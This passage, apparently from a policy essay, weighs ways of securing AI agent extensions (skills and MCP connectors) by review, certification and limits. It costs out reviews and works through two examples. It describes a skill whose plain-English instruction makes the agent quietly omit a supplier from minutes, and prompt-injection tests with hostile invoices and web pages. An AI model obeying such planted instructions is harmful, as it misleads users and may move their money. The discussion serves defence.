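Platforms and their customers could limit the harm that bad extensions do, instead of trying to find every one. Anderson gives an example that helps explain the appeal. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours finds about ten bugs. A defender who tests for 10,000 times as long finds about 100,000, or a tenth of the total. The defender therefore has a 10% chance of having found any given bug the attacker found, and a one in ten billion chance of having found all ten.

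The numbers are invented, and most extensions are much smaller than the program in the example. Anderson also points out that real bugs are often related, so one fix can remove many of them. But the example shows why even a well-funded reviewer shouldn't expect to find every bug.

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that an MCP tool's definition can specify how an agent calls the tool but can't guarantee that a particular call is authorised or safe in context. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* therefore recommends security rules that hold however the agent behaves. One such rule could require the user to confirm every outgoing message. Neither paper argues against reviewing extensions, and the second also recommends audited registries, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities.

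A limit of this kind works without access to the publisher's code, and it applies equally to a hobbyist, a large company and a thief. Users get more confirmation requests and lose some convenience. Its main weakness is that it can't stop an extension from misusing access that it needs. For example, no setting in Claude or ChatGPT could prevent the notes company from selling the notes it stores. Someone also has to decide how much access each extension should get, which is hard to do well without reviewing the extension.

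| Approach | Evidence available | Who pays | Who bears the loss | Speed of withdrawal | Can it cover small publishers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform review | Behaviour in its own product, but not remote code | The platform | Mostly users | Fast within its own product | Yes, mostly with software |
| Paid laboratory | Remote code, if the publisher agrees | Usually the publisher | Mostly users, unless the laboratory accepts liability | Slow, unless applications check its list | Only with very cheap checks |
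| Open registry | Names and any public code | Donors and volunteers | Users | Fast in the registry, slower in copies | Yes, for checks on names |
| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Users | Often slow | No |
| Organisation that uses the extension | Its own installation, and code if the contract allows | The organisation | The organisation and its customers | Almost immediate | Only the ones it uses |
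| Limits on every extension | Doesn't depend on the code | Application makers, and users through lost convenience | Users, but they should lose less | Almost immediate | Yes |

Since no single approach does well in every column, it makes sense to divide the work according to how much harm an extension could do.

### Dividing the work for a free notes skill

The retired bookkeeper's skill, which turns meeting notes into minutes, doesn't need a certificate. The registry where she posts it can check that she controls her account. The platform can scan every version, run the script in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and record the file's hash. The AI application can then run the script without internet access, let it read only the notes the user chooses, and ask the user before the agent sends the minutes to anyone.

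The bookkeeper would pay nothing. If the scan flagged 5% of skills and a reviewer spent half an hour on each of those, review time would average a minute and a half per skill, or $1.50 at $60 an hour. Reviewing one version of each of the 56,804 public skills that Yin and colleagues counted would cost about $85,000, plus the cost of running the scan. A large platform could easily afford that, though it would have to pay again for new versions.

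These checks would probably miss a skill designed to do its job badly. For example, an instruction in plain English could tell the agent to leave one supplier's name out of a meeting's minutes. The skill wouldn't contact a suspicious address or access a password, and the minutes would look normal to anyone who hadn't been at the meeting.

### Dividing the work for a connector that moves money

Suppose a small payments company offers a remote connector with a tool called `send_payment`. OpenAI and Anthropic would both normally keep it out of their directories. What is banned isn't always obvious to users, since OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* gave ordering groceries as an example of what an app could do. The ban makes the directories safer, but if the company offers its server as a custom connector instead, an extension that could empty a bank account may get less scrutiny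 than one that formats meeting minutes.

Outside ratings don't fill this gap. The company Pluto Security has published a record of a remote connector at an address belonging to the company Rillet. The record includes labels for financial operations and deleting data, but according to the record, nobody at Pluto reviewed the source code.

A better arrangement would give each party a task it can do well:

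- A financial regulator decides whether the payments company may handle customers' money.
- A laboratory that the platform has assigned reads the server code, attacks the connector with hostile invoices and web pages, and publishes its report. It repeats the relevant tests before each significant update.
- The payments company enforces a daily limit on its own server and confirms each new payee in its own app, where text from the chat can't change the name or amount.
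- The platform compares the tool definitions with the approved ones and blocks the tool if the laboratory withdraws its approval.

The payments company should also refund unauthorised payments, so that it has a reason to keep the connector secure between reviews. To use the certificate against a customer who disputed a payment, it would have to disclose the full report. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that rule would suit the laboratory.

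This would be expensive. If the first review takes 20 working days and the company makes 12 significant updates a year, each taking two days to check, the 44 days would cost $66,000 in the first year at $1,500 a day. That is $6.60 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers, but $330 for one with 200. The smaller company would probably have to stay out of the market or join a larger company's connector. With a limit of $200 a day, a customer who noticed a theft after five days would lose at most $1,000 before any refund.

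The laboratory could still inspect one program while the company ran another, unless the platform also required signed evidence of what was running on the server. A customer fooled by a forged invoice might also confirm the payee and amount in the app, and the connector would then send the money as instructed.
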